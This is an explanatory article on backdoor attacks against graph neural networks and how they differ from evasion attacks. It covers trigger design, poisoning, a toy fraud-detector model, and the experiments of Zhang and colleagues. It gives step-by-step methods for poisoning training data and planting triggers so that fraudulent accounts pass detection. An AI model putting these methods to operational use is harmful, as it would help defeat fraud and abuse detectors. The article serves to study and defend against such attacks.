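# Backdoor attacks on graph neural networks and how they differ from test-time evasion

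## Graph neural networks and the ways they can be attacked

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data made up of objects and the links between them, such as users and their friendships, accounts and the payments between them, or atoms and their chemical bonds. It computes a vector for each object by repeatedly combining that object's vector with those of its neighbours, then predicts a label from the result. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists financial analysis, traffic prediction and drug discovery among the uses. When a label decides whether a payment goes through or an account stays open, attackers have a reason to make the model predict the wrong one.

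An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model at test time to cause a wrong prediction. Data poisoning changes the training data to alter what the model learns. A backdoor attack tampers with training so that the model predicts a class chosen by the attacker (the target class) when the attacker adds a certain pattern (the trigger) to an input. Inputs without the trigger get ordinary predictions. Yang, Li and Li (2024) found in their survey, *Graph Neural Backdoor*, that most graph backdoors enter through poisoned data. An attacker who runs the training or supplies the trained model has other options, including setting the model's weights by hand.

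### How a GNN computes

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. Nodes usually have features, which are numbers describing, for example, the age of an account or which words appear in a paper's abstract.

Most GNNs fit a scheme that Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) set out in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* Each node $v$ starts with its own features as its vector, $h_v^{(0)} = X_v$. In round $k$ (a "layer" of the network) it collects the vectors of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(v)$ and merges them with its own:

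$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k)}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big)$$

After $k$ rounds a node's vector reflects everything within $k$ steps of it. Real models often stop at two.

The simplest rule is averaging. One version, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, replaces each node's vector with

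$$h_v^{(k)} = \sigma\big(W \cdot \text{MEAN}(\{h_v^{(k-1)}\} \cup \{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\})\big)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights that training adjusts and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, typically one that sets negative numbers to zero.

If each node has a single feature and $W = 1$, only the averaging matters. Node A has feature 0 and two neighbours, B and C, also at 0, so one round gives A the value (0 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0. Attaching a new node D, with feature 1, to A changes the result of that round to (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/4, without any edit to the features of A, B or C. In the next round the disturbance reaches B, which has no edge to D, because B averages its own 0 with A's 1/4 and gets 1/8.

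How far A moves depends on how many neighbours it has and on the rule for combining them. If A had 98 neighbours at 0 instead of two, D would shift the average by only 1/100. The graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used architecture, divides each neighbour's contribution by the square root of the product of the two nodes' edge counts, counting each node as its own neighbour. In the small example, that makes D's contribution $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35. The Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) of Xu and colleagues adds neighbours up instead of averaging them, so D adds its full 1 to the sum however many neighbours A has. They chose addition because an average keeps the proportions of different neighbours but loses their number, and a maximum loses both.

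An attacker can therefore change a node's representation without altering the node itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) used this in Nettack, an early attack on GNNs. The paper distinguishes the target node, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the nodes the attacker controls. It calls an attack an "influencer attack" when the attacker does not control the target. In the paper's example, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change the model's prediction for another account that he cannot access. A standard image classifier is not vulnerable to this at test time because it processes each image separately, so the attacker has to alter the image itself. A more recent attack, in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025), perturbs the features of other sensors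 and leaves the target sensor unchanged.

Averaging over neighbours helps because of homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or labels. Papers mostly cite papers on the same subject, so an unlabelled paper's neighbours are decent evidence of its subject. An attacker can exploit this by changing a node's links. *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of credit prediction, where an applicant can disguise himself by adding a friendship link.

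### Classifying nodes and classifying graphs

In node classification, the model predicts a label for each node, such as whether an account is fake, and the nodes usually belong to one large graph. In graph classification, each example is a whole graph with a single label, such as whether a network of transactions is fraudulent.

The second task needs one more step, the readout, which combines the final node vectors into one vector for the graph, $h_G = \text{READOUT}(\{h_v^{(K)} : v \in G\})$. A classifier then uses $h_G$ as its input. The readout can be a simple sum or mean. In the example above, nodes A, B, C and D have the values 1/4, 0, 0 and 1/2 after one round, so a mean readout gives 3/16. Without D it would give 0, so adding one node changes the vector for the whole graph. More elaborate readouts merge nodes into clusters in stages, but *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*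 (2026) reports that a simple sum or mean is still hard to beat on many graph-classification benchmarks, so the arithmetic here is close to what working models do.

The same practical problem can be framed as either node classification or graph classification. Dai and colleagues class fraud detection in transaction networks as node classification. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) turned it into graph classification in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*. They extracted each Bitcoin transaction together with the transactions that had exchanged funds with it (its "ego network") and gave the whole graph one label. They did the same with Twitter users and their followers. The only node feature they used was degree, the node's number of edges, so adding an edge to one of these graphs changes its features as well as its structure.

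The task affects how far an attacker's trigger spreads. When the data consists of separate graphs, a trigger in one does not change the vectors of the others. In a single large graph, a trigger attached to one node also affects the nodes around it, as D's value affected B.

Graph learning can also be transductive or inductive. In transductive learning, the training graph includes the test nodes with their features and edges but without their labels. An example is sorting all the papers in a fixed citation network by subject when only a few are labeled. In inductive learning, the test nodes or graphs are absent from training, as when a platform scores a newly opened account. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for the inductive case and tested it on new Reddit posts and on protein networks excluded from training. The graph classifiers of Zhang and colleagues are also inductive, since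 they are trained on two thirds of the graphs and tested on the rest.

Evasion and poisoning overlap in transductive learning, where the test nodes belong to the training graph, because anyone who alters a test node before training also alters the training data. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion against a frozen model is unrealistic in this setting and that a fair test has to retrain the model on the altered graph. That seems right for a fixed citation network, but much less so for a fraud detector that keeps the same weights for weeks while new accounts arrive.

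### From pixels to subgraphs

Work on neural-network backdoors began with images. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays an outside party to train a model and checks only its accuracy on a private set of ordinary examples before accepting it. Their first trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit image, a spot that is always dark in the originals. They added copies of training images with the pixel switched on and the label changed, then trained as usual. The attack worked for all 90 pairs of a source digit and a wrong target digit. At most 0.09% of the images with the pixel failed to get the attacker's label, and the error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points over a clean model's, too little for the user's check to reveal the backdoor.

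The next experiment used American street signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. Depending on the sticker, the backdoored models classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the clean model.

Gu and colleagues also contrasted backdoors with adversarial examples, the inputs that evasion attacks produce. They described adversarial examples as bugs in benign models, whereas backdoors are planted deliberately. They expected backdoors to remain possible even if researchers learned to stop adversarial examples, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of inputs and treat those inputs differently. They offered no experiment to support this argument, but it gives a reason to doubt that a defence against evasion will also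 stop backdoors.

A graph has no direct equivalent of the corner pixel. Zhang and colleagues point out that graphs lack the coordinates used to locate a pixel, and that the graphs a GNN receives differ in size. A node's neighbours also have no natural order. Averaging or summing them gives the same result in any order, and the readout is usually unaffected by order too. The model therefore has to recognise the trigger by its shape or features, wherever it sits, which is why most graph triggers are small subgraphs.

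Graphs also vary in size, which makes it harder to choose a trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the Twitter networks have 63 nodes on average and the Bitcoin networks between 11 and 12. A trigger with a fifth as many nodes as the average Twitter network has 13, more than a typical Bitcoin network has in total.

The attacker also cannot make the trigger arbitrarily faint, because an edge is either present or absent, whereas a pixel can brighten by one per cent. Sun and colleagues add that it is unclear what "imperceptible" should mean for a graph, since nobody inspects a large one by eye. Any claim that a graph trigger is stealthy depends on which measure of similarity was chosen and how good that measure is.

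### Two metrics and a baseline

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that a model labels correctly. The gap between a clean model's clean accuracy and a backdoored model's is the damage that a suspicious user might notice. Zhang and colleagues use "clean accuracy" only for the clean model and call the backdoored model's accuracy on the same clean inputs "backdoor accuracy". Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class.

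Suppose a test set holds 100 fraudulent and 100 legitimate transaction graphs, and the attacker's target class is "legitimate". A clean model labels 170 of the 200 correctly, a clean accuracy of 85%. The backdoored model labels 166 correctly, or 83%. When the attacker inserts the trigger into the 100 fraudulent graphs, the backdoored model labels 80 of them legitimate, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 80%. The ASR excludes the legitimate graphs because the model would mostly label them legitimate even without the trigger.

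ASR and clean accuracy need to be read together. A broken model that labeled everything "legitimate" would have an ASR of 100%, but its clean accuracy of 50% would show that it was broken.

Even together, they don't measure how often the clean model would assign the target class to the same triggered graphs. Suppose 20 of the clean model's 30 mistakes are on fraudulent graphs, so that it already assigns the target class to 20% of them without any attack. Suppose also that inserting the trigger, which rewires part of the graph, raises the clean model's rate to 30%. Those 30 graphs would have been misclassified without any tampering with training, so the backdoor itself accounts for 50 of the 80 percentage points.

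This is not a hypothetical worry. Zhang and colleagues ran the comparison on their own attack, with these results for graphs whose true class is not the target:

| Share assigned to the target class | Bitcoin | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 40% | 19% |
| Clean model, trigger inserted | 51% | 24% |
| Backdoored model, trigger inserted | 78% | 82% |

Poisoned training adds 27 points to the attack's success rate on Bitcoin and 58 on Twitter, about twice as much, although the final rates are similar at 78% and 82%. The Bitcoin classifier was weak even without poisoning, with 73% accuracy on clean data in a two-class task. When a classifier is this weak, a good part of the attack's success comes from errors it would make anyway.

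## How a backdoor differs from evasion

In the table above, the row for the clean model with the trigger inserted records an evasion attack, because nobody had tampered with that model. The attacker alters the test graphs in the same way for the backdoored model, so a definition that separates the two attacks must include whether someone tampered with the model, as well as how the input was altered.

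### Evasion as a search over inputs

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, gave an early formal statement of graph evasion. The attacker starts with a trained classifier and a graph $G$, and looks for a modified graph $\tilde G$ that the classifier gets wrong. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Projective Ranking-based GNN Evasion Attacks*, also wrote down the version for an attacker who wants one particular class, $y_t$. For a single graph it is

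$$\max_{\tilde G}\ \mathbb{1}\big[f_\theta(\tilde G) = y_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{I}(G, \tilde G; k) = 1$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the model $f$, with weights $\theta$, predicts the target class, and 0 otherwise. The function $\mathcal{I}$ equals 1 if the two graphs still count as equivalent under a budget of $k$ changes. The attacker varies only $\tilde G$, while the weights $\theta$ stay constant.

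Without the equivalence constraint the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace $G$ with a genuine example of class $y_t$, which the model would classify correctly. Dai, Li and colleagues define equivalence in two ways. One uses a gold-standard classifier to confirm that the true label has not changed. The other, for the many cases where no such classifier exists, allows fewer than $m$ edge changes, all between nodes within a few steps of each other. In a friendship network, this rules out a sudden burst of new friends or a friendship with someone who shares no friends with the user.

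Even an attacker who can change only a few edges has many options to search. Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers that many of these studies use, has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so there are that many ways to add or delete one edge and about 6.7 trillion ways to change two. The attacker also can't simply follow a gradient, because an edge is either present or absent.

GradArgmax, a method from Dai, Li and colleagues, gives every pair of nodes a coefficient, 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not. It computes how much a small change in each coefficient would change the model's loss (the gradient), adds or deletes the edge with the largest effect, and repeats until it reaches its edit budget. This requires full access to the model. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues object that the method picks the best edit at each step without considering later ones, and that it fails where the gradient is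 zero.

The same 2018 paper introduced RL-S2V, which uses reinforcement learning and needs only the classifier's predictions. The attacking program edits one edge at a time and receives a reward of 1 if the final graph fools the classifier and −1 if it doesn't. It chooses the two ends of each edge one after the other, which cuts the options at each step from the order of $n^2$ to the order of $n$ for a graph of $n$ nodes. Once trained, the program can propose edits for new graphs without further access to the classifier.

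Nettack edits node features as well as edges, greedily making one change at a time. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018) explains that the edits must preserve the graph's degree distribution and the patterns of which features occur together. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes Nettack among the attacks it compares.

An attacker who cannot edit existing nodes can inject new ones. *GUAP* (2023) describes two early methods. One inserts nodes greedily and uses a second network, a discriminator, to choose features that make the new nodes hard to tell from the originals. The other designs the new nodes with reinforcement learning. An injected node resembles a trigger and can be identical to one. For example, both can be a fake account with a chosen profile and a link to the target.

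### A backdoor as a search over training data

A backdoor attacker chooses two things together, the changes to the training data and the trigger. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, state the problem for node classification. Leaving out their constraints on size and similarity, it reads

$$\min_{V_P,\ \theta_g}\ \sum_{i \in V_U} \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\big)$$

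$$\text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i \in V_L} \ell\big(f_\theta(G_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{i \in V_P} \ell\big(f_\theta(a(G_i, g_i)),\, y_t\big)$$

$G_i$ is the neighbourhood that the model uses to classify node $i$, $g_i$ is the trigger for that node, and $a$ attaches the trigger to the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ is small when the prediction matches the label it is compared with. $V_P$ is the set of nodes the attacker poisons, and $\theta_g$ is the set of weights of a small network that generates the triggers. With a fixed trigger, every $g_i$ is the same and there is no generator to train.

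The second line is the victim's training, which produces the weights $\theta^*$. It fits the ordinary labelled nodes $V_L$ to their labels $y_i$, and the poisoned nodes, which carry triggers, to the target class $y_t$. In the first line, the attacker aims for a model with those weights to predict $y_t$ for unlabelled nodes $V_U$ once they carry triggers. This is a bilevel problem because the attacker's optimisation contains the victim's.

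To solve the backdoor problem exactly, an attacker would have to pick some nodes to poison and a trigger, train a model to completion, measure how often the trigger works, then adjust the choice and train again. This is a bilevel problem. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) note in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* that such problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear, so no known efficient method solves all of them. Attackers therefore approximate a solution, often by updating the trigger against a surrogate model that they train alongside it.

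The attacker's line contains no term for clean accuracy because the victim also wants the model to work and trains for that through the sum over $V_L$. *Link-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) makes the requirement explicit for link prediction, the task of predicting whether an edge exists between two nodes. The backdoored model $f_{\hat\theta}$ must give the same answer as the clean model on every graph without the trigger, $f_{\hat\theta}(G) = f_\theta(G)$. Actual attacks fall short of this ideal, with a small drop in accuracy.

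Other papers also define a backdoor as a combination of training-time and test-time changes. Gosch and colleagues use "poisoning" for attacks confined to training and "backdoor" for joint changes at both times. In their setting, a poisoner tries to cause errors across the test nodes, while a backdoor attacker wants errors only on the test nodes he controls. Li, Pang and Wang (2024), in *Practicable Black-box Evasion Attacks on Link Prediction in Dynamic Graphs*, class backdoors as a special type of poisoning that also perturbs the test graphs, so the two definitions differ only in how they categorize the attack.

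In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the capabilities an attacker needs. Evasion requires control over test data. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data. "Training data" is a little narrow, because an attacker can also create a backdoor by altering a model's parameters directly, which the taxonomy covers in its own category.

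### A weakness that was not there before

A toy model shows how poisoning can create a vulnerability that no evasion attack could have found. Suppose a fraud detector gives each account the score

$$s = 2x - 1 + w \cdot r$$

and approves accounts with a positive score. The feature $x$ is 1 for legitimate accounts and 0 for fraudulent ones, and the attacker cannot change it. The quantity $r$ is the average, over an account and its neighbours, of a second feature that is 0 for every account in the clean data, such as an obscure profile setting nobody uses. Training adjusts only the weight $w$, which starts at 0.

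Gradient descent changes $w$ in proportion to $r$. Since $r$ is 0 in every clean example, $w$ stays at 0 and the feature has no effect on the clean model's score. A fraudulent account scores −1. If it has two neighbours and the fraudster links it to a third account with the odd setting switched on, $r$ becomes (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/4, but the score is still −1 because $w$ is 0, and adding more such neighbours would not change it.

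Now the attacker adds fraudulent accounts to the training data, each labelled "legitimate" and given one of these odd neighbours. Only $w \cdot r$ can raise their scores, so training increases $w$. At $r = 1/4$, the score is positive when $w$ is above 4. Suppose training stops at $w = 6$.

| Account | $x$ | $r$ | Clean model ($w = 0$) | Backdoored model ($w = 6$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, no trigger | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
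| Fraudulent, no trigger | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Fraudulent, one trigger neighbour | 0 | 1/4 | −1 | +0.5 |

Both models have a clean accuracy of 100%, but the trigger's success rate goes from 0% to 100%. Testing on clean accounts would not reveal the difference, because $r$ is 0 for all of them and the two models therefore score them identically.

Averaging limits the backdoor by diluting its trigger, just as it dilutes an evasion attack. A fraudster with nine neighbours who adds one trigger neighbour gets $r = 1/11$ and a score of about −0.45. He needs three trigger neighbours to get past the detector.

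The toy example is simpler than real cases in two ways. Real networks usually start from small random weights, so an unused feature has a slight effect even in a clean model. With $w = 0.1$, the trigger would move the fraudster from −1 to −0.975. More importantly, many graph triggers consist of edges that also occur in ordinary graphs, and those edges affect a clean model's output too. That is why the trigger had some effect even on Zhang and colleagues' clean models.

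### The two attacks compared

| | Evasion | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The test input | Training data, the training process or the weights, and later the test input |
| Timing | Any time after training | Before or during training, then again at test time |
| Effect on parameters | None | Changes them |
| Knowledge of the model | Ranges from full access to a few queries | May need none, but attackers often need the training data |
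| Cost per new target | A new search, unless the attack is universal | Attaching a trigger, once the backdoor is in place |
| Untouched inputs | Same predictions, outside the reach of the change | Nearly the same, if the attack goes well |

Zheng and colleagues list three differences, two of which are convincing. Evasion exploits weaknesses in a finished model, whereas a backdoor exploits the model's training, and only the backdoor alters the parameters. They add that a backdoor attacker can reuse a preset trigger, while an evasion attacker has to optimise each sample with information from the model. This third difference is less convincing because their own attack optimises its trigger with gradients from the target model, or from a surrogate if the target is hidden, and some evasion attacks reuse one pattern for every target.

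Evasion attackers have a large advantage in access. A bank that trains its fraud detector on its own vetted records gives a poisoner very little opportunity to tamper with the training data, but its customers still make payments, and each payment changes the graph the model takes as input. As Zhang, Yuan and colleagues point out, an evasion attacker can strike at any time once the model is in use. A backdoor attacker has to act before then and still be able to alter the input later, so at test time he needs everything an evasion attacker does except, perhaps, knowledge of the model.

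Dai, Lin and colleagues think access to training is easier to get than it sounds. Social networks get many of their labels for malicious users from user reports, so an attacker can plant wrong labels by filing false reports. He can also attach triggers by linking fake accounts to the accounts he wants to poison. They contrast this with editing links between existing users, whom the attacker doesn't control. The argument is plausible for an open platform that trains on user reports but weak for the bank. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because an evasion attacker can use fake accounts just as well.

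Backdoor and evasion attacks differ less in how much the attacker must know about the model. Dai, Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of knowledge for evasion: full access, predictions with confidence scores, predicted labels only, and, most restricted, queries on some examples when the attacker has to attack others. Li and colleagues worked near the restricted end, attacking models that predict the next set of links in a changing network. They report that an earlier attack on such models needed millions of queries. Their own method shares what it learns from each target network with the others and works with a small fixed number of queries per network.

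Some backdoor attacks need no queries. Dai, Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker has the training data but does not know the victim's architecture. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (2024) describes an attack that uses a single node as the trigger and needs neither gradients nor a surrogate model. With about 1% of the training data poisoned, it reports an ASR above 89% and a loss of clean accuracy below one percentage point. The attacker can succeed with so little knowledge of the model because the victim's training fits it to the trigger, whatever its architecture.

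Dai, Lin and colleagues argue that backdoors also require less computation than evasion attacks "once the backdoor is injected". They point out that attacks such as Nettack must calculate the best edges to change for each target, and that this computation grows with the square of the number of nodes, whereas a backdoor attacker only has to attach a trigger to each new target. They see the greatest benefit in inductive settings, where new targets keep arriving.

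That condition can be hard to meet. Suppose a backdoor works on 90% of triggered accounts once it is in place, but only three poisoning attempts in ten get past the platform's checks and survive training. Before the attempt, the attacker's expected success rate is 27%, and a failed attempt fails for every target at once. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports that existing graph backdoors perform poorly when the attacker cannot change labels, because the poisoned nodes' ordinary neighbours influence the prediction more than the trigger does. Similarly, in the toy model, a legitimate account with a trigger already scores +1 under its correct label, so training does little to increase $w$.

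The last row of the table needs a qualification for large graphs, because an evasion attack on one node can also change the predictions for its neighbours. Nodes beyond the reach of the model's layers keep exactly the same predictions. With a backdoor, no node's prediction is guaranteed to stay the same, because the attack changes weights that the model uses for every input.

### Cases near the line

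Some attacks change the training data but use no trigger, so by the definitions above they are poisoning and not backdoors. The attacker might corrupt enough labels to make the whole model inaccurate, or aim at a few specific test nodes, which NIST calls targeted poisoning. He doesn't alter the test input, and he can't extend the attack to a new target once training ends.

*A semantic backdoor attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023) is harder to place.

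Some of the test graphs in its experiments already contained the trigger nodes, which activated the backdoor without any modification. The attack reached an ASR of about 99.9% with less than 5% of the training data poisoned. Under a strict reading of Gosch and colleagues or NIST, this is not a backdoor attack, because nobody changes the test data. Yet the model is accurate on ordinary graphs and predicts the target class when a certain pattern is present, like any other backdoored model. It seems more useful to define the backdoor by that behaviour than by who put the pattern there.

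Transductive learning makes it harder to separate attacks by timing, because changing a test node before training also changes the training data. This is why papers classify Nettack differently. Zügner and colleagues present it as both a test-time and a poisoning attack, Dai, Lin and colleagues cite it as poisoning, and Zheng and colleagues group it with the adversarial attacks that leave the model's parameters unchanged. The algorithm can produce the same edits in each case, and the difference is whether someone retrains the model afterwards.

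Retraining the toy model does not automatically turn such a change into a backdoor. If the odd neighbour is attached only to an unlabelled account, $r$ is still 0 for every labelled account, so $w$ stays at 0. If the attacker also links it to some labelled accounts, $w$ can move, and a trigger may begin to work. So even in a transductive setting, one can check whether the altered graph changed the weights in a way that makes the same pattern work on other nodes. Dai, Lin and colleagues avoid the difficulty by keeping their test nodes out of the training graph.

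Universal evasion attacks challenge the distinction more seriously because they apply one pattern to many inputs. In *Graph Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Zang, Xie and colleagues (2020) looked for a small set of "anchor nodes" in a graph. To attack any target, the attacker flips the target's connections to the anchors, deleting the edges that exist and adding those that don't. Their algorithm keeps the model's weights fixed and goes through the labelled training nodes one by one. Whenever the current anchors fail to fool the model on a node, it computes the smallest adjustment that would succeed and adds it to a running score for each potential anchor. At the end of each pass, it keeps the nodes that score above 0.5 as anchors.

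On Cora, an average of about eight anchors changed the predicted class for 84% of test nodes, and in one run six were enough for 80%. Randomly chosen anchors changed fewer than 40%, even when hundreds were used. The attacker computes the anchors once and needs no further computation for each target, which removes much of the efficiency advantage claimed for backdoors. Anchors found on one model also worked on several others. The attack was much weaker on a dense network of political blogs, where about 27 anchors changed only 43% of predictions, because a few new links have little effect on a node that already has many.

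Nearly all the anchors in a given run belonged to one class, and 99.9% of the successful attacks on Cora moved the target into that class. The attack therefore exploits homophily by giving the target misleading neighbours.

In *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network* (Dai, Zhu and Luo, 2020), the attacker chooses the target class in advance, picks a few "attack nodes" from that class, and connects fake nodes to them. The fake nodes start with all features set to 0. The algorithm then switches on one feature at a time, choosing whichever most increases the model's tendency to predict the target class across a sample of other nodes. To attack a victim node, the attacker then only has to link it to the attack nodes. The fake nodes are two steps away from the victim, so a two-layer model carries their features to it. With three attack nodes and six fake nodes, the average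 success rate over three datasets was 83%.

The evasion attack by Dai, Zhu and Luo would look like a backdoor to someone watching only the deployed model. A small, reusable subgraph sends almost any node to a class the attacker chose, while ordinary nodes get ordinary predictions. Since both kinds of attack can be reusable, have a fixed target class and take little work per target, the difference between them lies in what causes the misclassification. Dai, Zhu and Luo had to find a pattern that an honestly trained model already misclassified, and they needed the model's gradients to do so. A backdoor attacker can pick a pattern that has no particular effect on a clean model and use the victim's training to make the model associate it with the target class.

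The two attacks therefore need different remedies. If the owner finds the poisoned examples and retrains without them, the toy model's $w$ returns to 0 and the trigger stops working. Retraining on clean data does much less against the anchor nodes, because the new model will again learn that neighbours tend to share a label.

Optimised triggers fall between the two. Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, studied the overlap in image classifiers and other non-graph models, and wrote a single objective that covers both attacks:

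$$\min_{\theta \in \mathcal{F}_\delta(\theta_\circ)}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_\circ \in \mathcal{T}} \Big[ \min_{x \in \mathcal{F}_\epsilon(x_\circ)} \ell(x, t; \theta) \Big]$$

The attacker may move each input $x_\circ$ in the target set $\mathcal{T}$ by up to $\epsilon$, and may change the original model $\theta_\circ$ as long as its behaviour on other inputs shifts by no more than $\delta$. The attack is evasion when $\delta = 0$ and there is one target input, and poisoning without a trigger when $\epsilon = 0$. A backdoor attack changes both the inputs and the model, using the same perturbation for every input and a single target class $t$. The trigger is therefore a universal perturbation for which the attacker has also prepared the model.

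Pang and colleagues found that changes to the input and changes to the model reinforce each other, so small changes to both achieve much more than a small change to either alone. An attacker can also trade one for the other, for example by using a fainter trigger and altering the model more heavily. When an attack changes both, how much of its success counts as evasion and how much as a backdoor is a matter of degree that has to be measured.

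The clean-model comparison that Zhang and colleagues ran for their random trigger is necessary, and it matters more for optimised triggers, because the optimisation may find patterns that also fool clean models. Published graph examples of this control are hard to find. For instance, Dai, Lin and colleagues compare earlier backdoor attacks under two simple defences, but their table gives only the clean model's accuracy, not its response to the triggers. Dai, Zhu and Luo achieved 83% against untampered models, which shows how large that response could be, at least for a pattern designed with full access to the model. If an optimised trigger worked nearly as well on a clean model as on a backdoored one, the attacker would gain little by tampering with the training data.

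## A fixed subgraph as the trigger: Zhang et al.

Zhang and colleagues published their attack online in June 2020 and presented it a year later at SACMAT, a conference on access control. They wanted a single pattern that would work on any graph and require no knowledge of the model, because evasion attacks on graph classifiers at the time had limited success against unknown models.

### Writing the trigger into a graph

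The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker draws a random subgraph with $t$ nodes, which becomes the trigger.
2. He picks a small share of the training graphs at random and writes the trigger into each of them.
3. He gives all of these graphs the target class as their label.
4. The victim trains a model on the data as usual.
5. At test time, the attacker writes the same trigger into any graph he wants the model to misclassify.

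To insert the trigger into a graph, the attacker chooses $t$ of the graph's nodes at random, matches them at random to the trigger's nodes, and replaces all the connections among them with the trigger's. Suppose the graph is a chain of six nodes, 1–2–3–4–5–6, and the trigger has nodes a, b and c and edges a–b and b–c. If a is matched to node 2, b to node 5 and c to node 3, the attacker adds the edges 2–5 and 5–3 and deletes 2–3, because a and c have no edge between them in the trigger. All other edges stay the same.

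If a graph has fewer nodes than the trigger, the trigger replaces the whole graph. The result would hardly satisfy the equivalence constraint on evasion attacks, which requires the modified graph to count as a version of the same input.

Four parameters define the attack. The trigger size is the number of nodes, $t$. The trigger density is the share of possible edges that the trigger contains:

$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)}$$

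where $e$ is its number of edges. The trigger in the example has two of three possible edges, a density of 0.67. A complete subgraph, with every pair connected, has a density of 1 and would be easy to tell apart from most natural patterns, but a defender could search for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore use random subgraphs, which a dense-subgraph detector rarely found.

The third parameter is the synthesis method, which determines how the subgraph is generated. The default is the Erdős-Rényi model, which connects each pair of nodes independently with probability $\rho$. The two alternatives produce subgraphs that look more like parts of real networks. The small-world model places the nodes in a ring, connects each to its $k = \lceil (t-1)\rho \rceil$ nearest neighbours, and then moves one end of each edge to a random node with a set probability (0.8 in these experiments). Preferential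 attachment starts with $k$ unconnected nodes and adds the others one at a time, connecting each new node to $k$ existing nodes and favouring those that already have many edges.

Preferential attachment cannot produce a dense trigger. It adds $t-k$ nodes with $k$ edges each, so the trigger has $k(t-k)$ edges in total. Setting this equal to $\rho\, t(t-1)/2$ and solving for $k$ gives the formula in the paper, before rounding up:

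$$k = \frac{t - \sqrt{t^2 - 2t(t-1)\rho}}{2}$$

The square root is not real when $\rho$ exceeds $t/(2(t-1))$, which is just over one half for all but the smallest triggers, so comparisons between the three methods use a density of 0.4.

The last parameter, poisoning intensity, is the share of training graphs that the attacker alters.

The attacker only needs to be able to alter some training graphs and their labels, and later the test graphs he targets. He does not need to know the victim model's architecture, weights or training settings. Zhang and colleagues imagine a dataset crowdsourced from users, some of whom work for the attacker.

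### The experiments

Besides the Bitcoin and Twitter graphs, Zhang and colleagues used COLLAB, a standard benchmark in which each graph contains a researcher and their collaborators. The task is to predict which of three fields of physics the researcher works in. By default, the trigger has 20% as many nodes as the dataset's average graph (rounded up) and a density of 0.8, and the attacker poisons 5% of the training graphs. The last four rows of this table follow from those settings and the dataset sizes.

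| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 658 | 1,481 | 5,000 |
| Average nodes per graph | 11.5 | 63.1 | 73.5 |
| Average graph density | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Nodes in the trigger | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Expected edges in the trigger | 2.4 | 62 | 84 |
| Poisoned training graphs | 22 | 49 | 166 |
| Test graphs outside the target class | 110 | 245 | 866 |

The trigger takes up a fifth of the nodes but a much smaller share of the possible edges. A Twitter network of average size has 1,953 pairs of nodes, and the trigger sets the connections for 78 of them. Some of those pairs already match the trigger, so at average density the attacker adds about 30 edges and deletes about 8, in a graph with roughly 1,000 edges.

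The attack worked about equally well on GIN and on two other architectures, SAGPool and HGP-SL, which shrink the graph in stages before classifying it. These are the results on Twitter:

| | GIN | SAGPool | HGP-SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, accuracy on clean graphs | 71% | 69% | 72% |
| Backdoored model, accuracy on clean graphs | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| Attack success rate | 82% | 81% | 84% |

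On the other two datasets, GIN's clean accuracy fell from 73% to 70% (Bitcoin) and from 78% to 75% (COLLAB). The attack's success rate rose with trigger size, trigger density and the share of poisoned graphs. With a trigger 30% the size of the average Twitter network, the success rate reached 90% and clean accuracy fell by three points.

### Trigger in training, in testing, or in both

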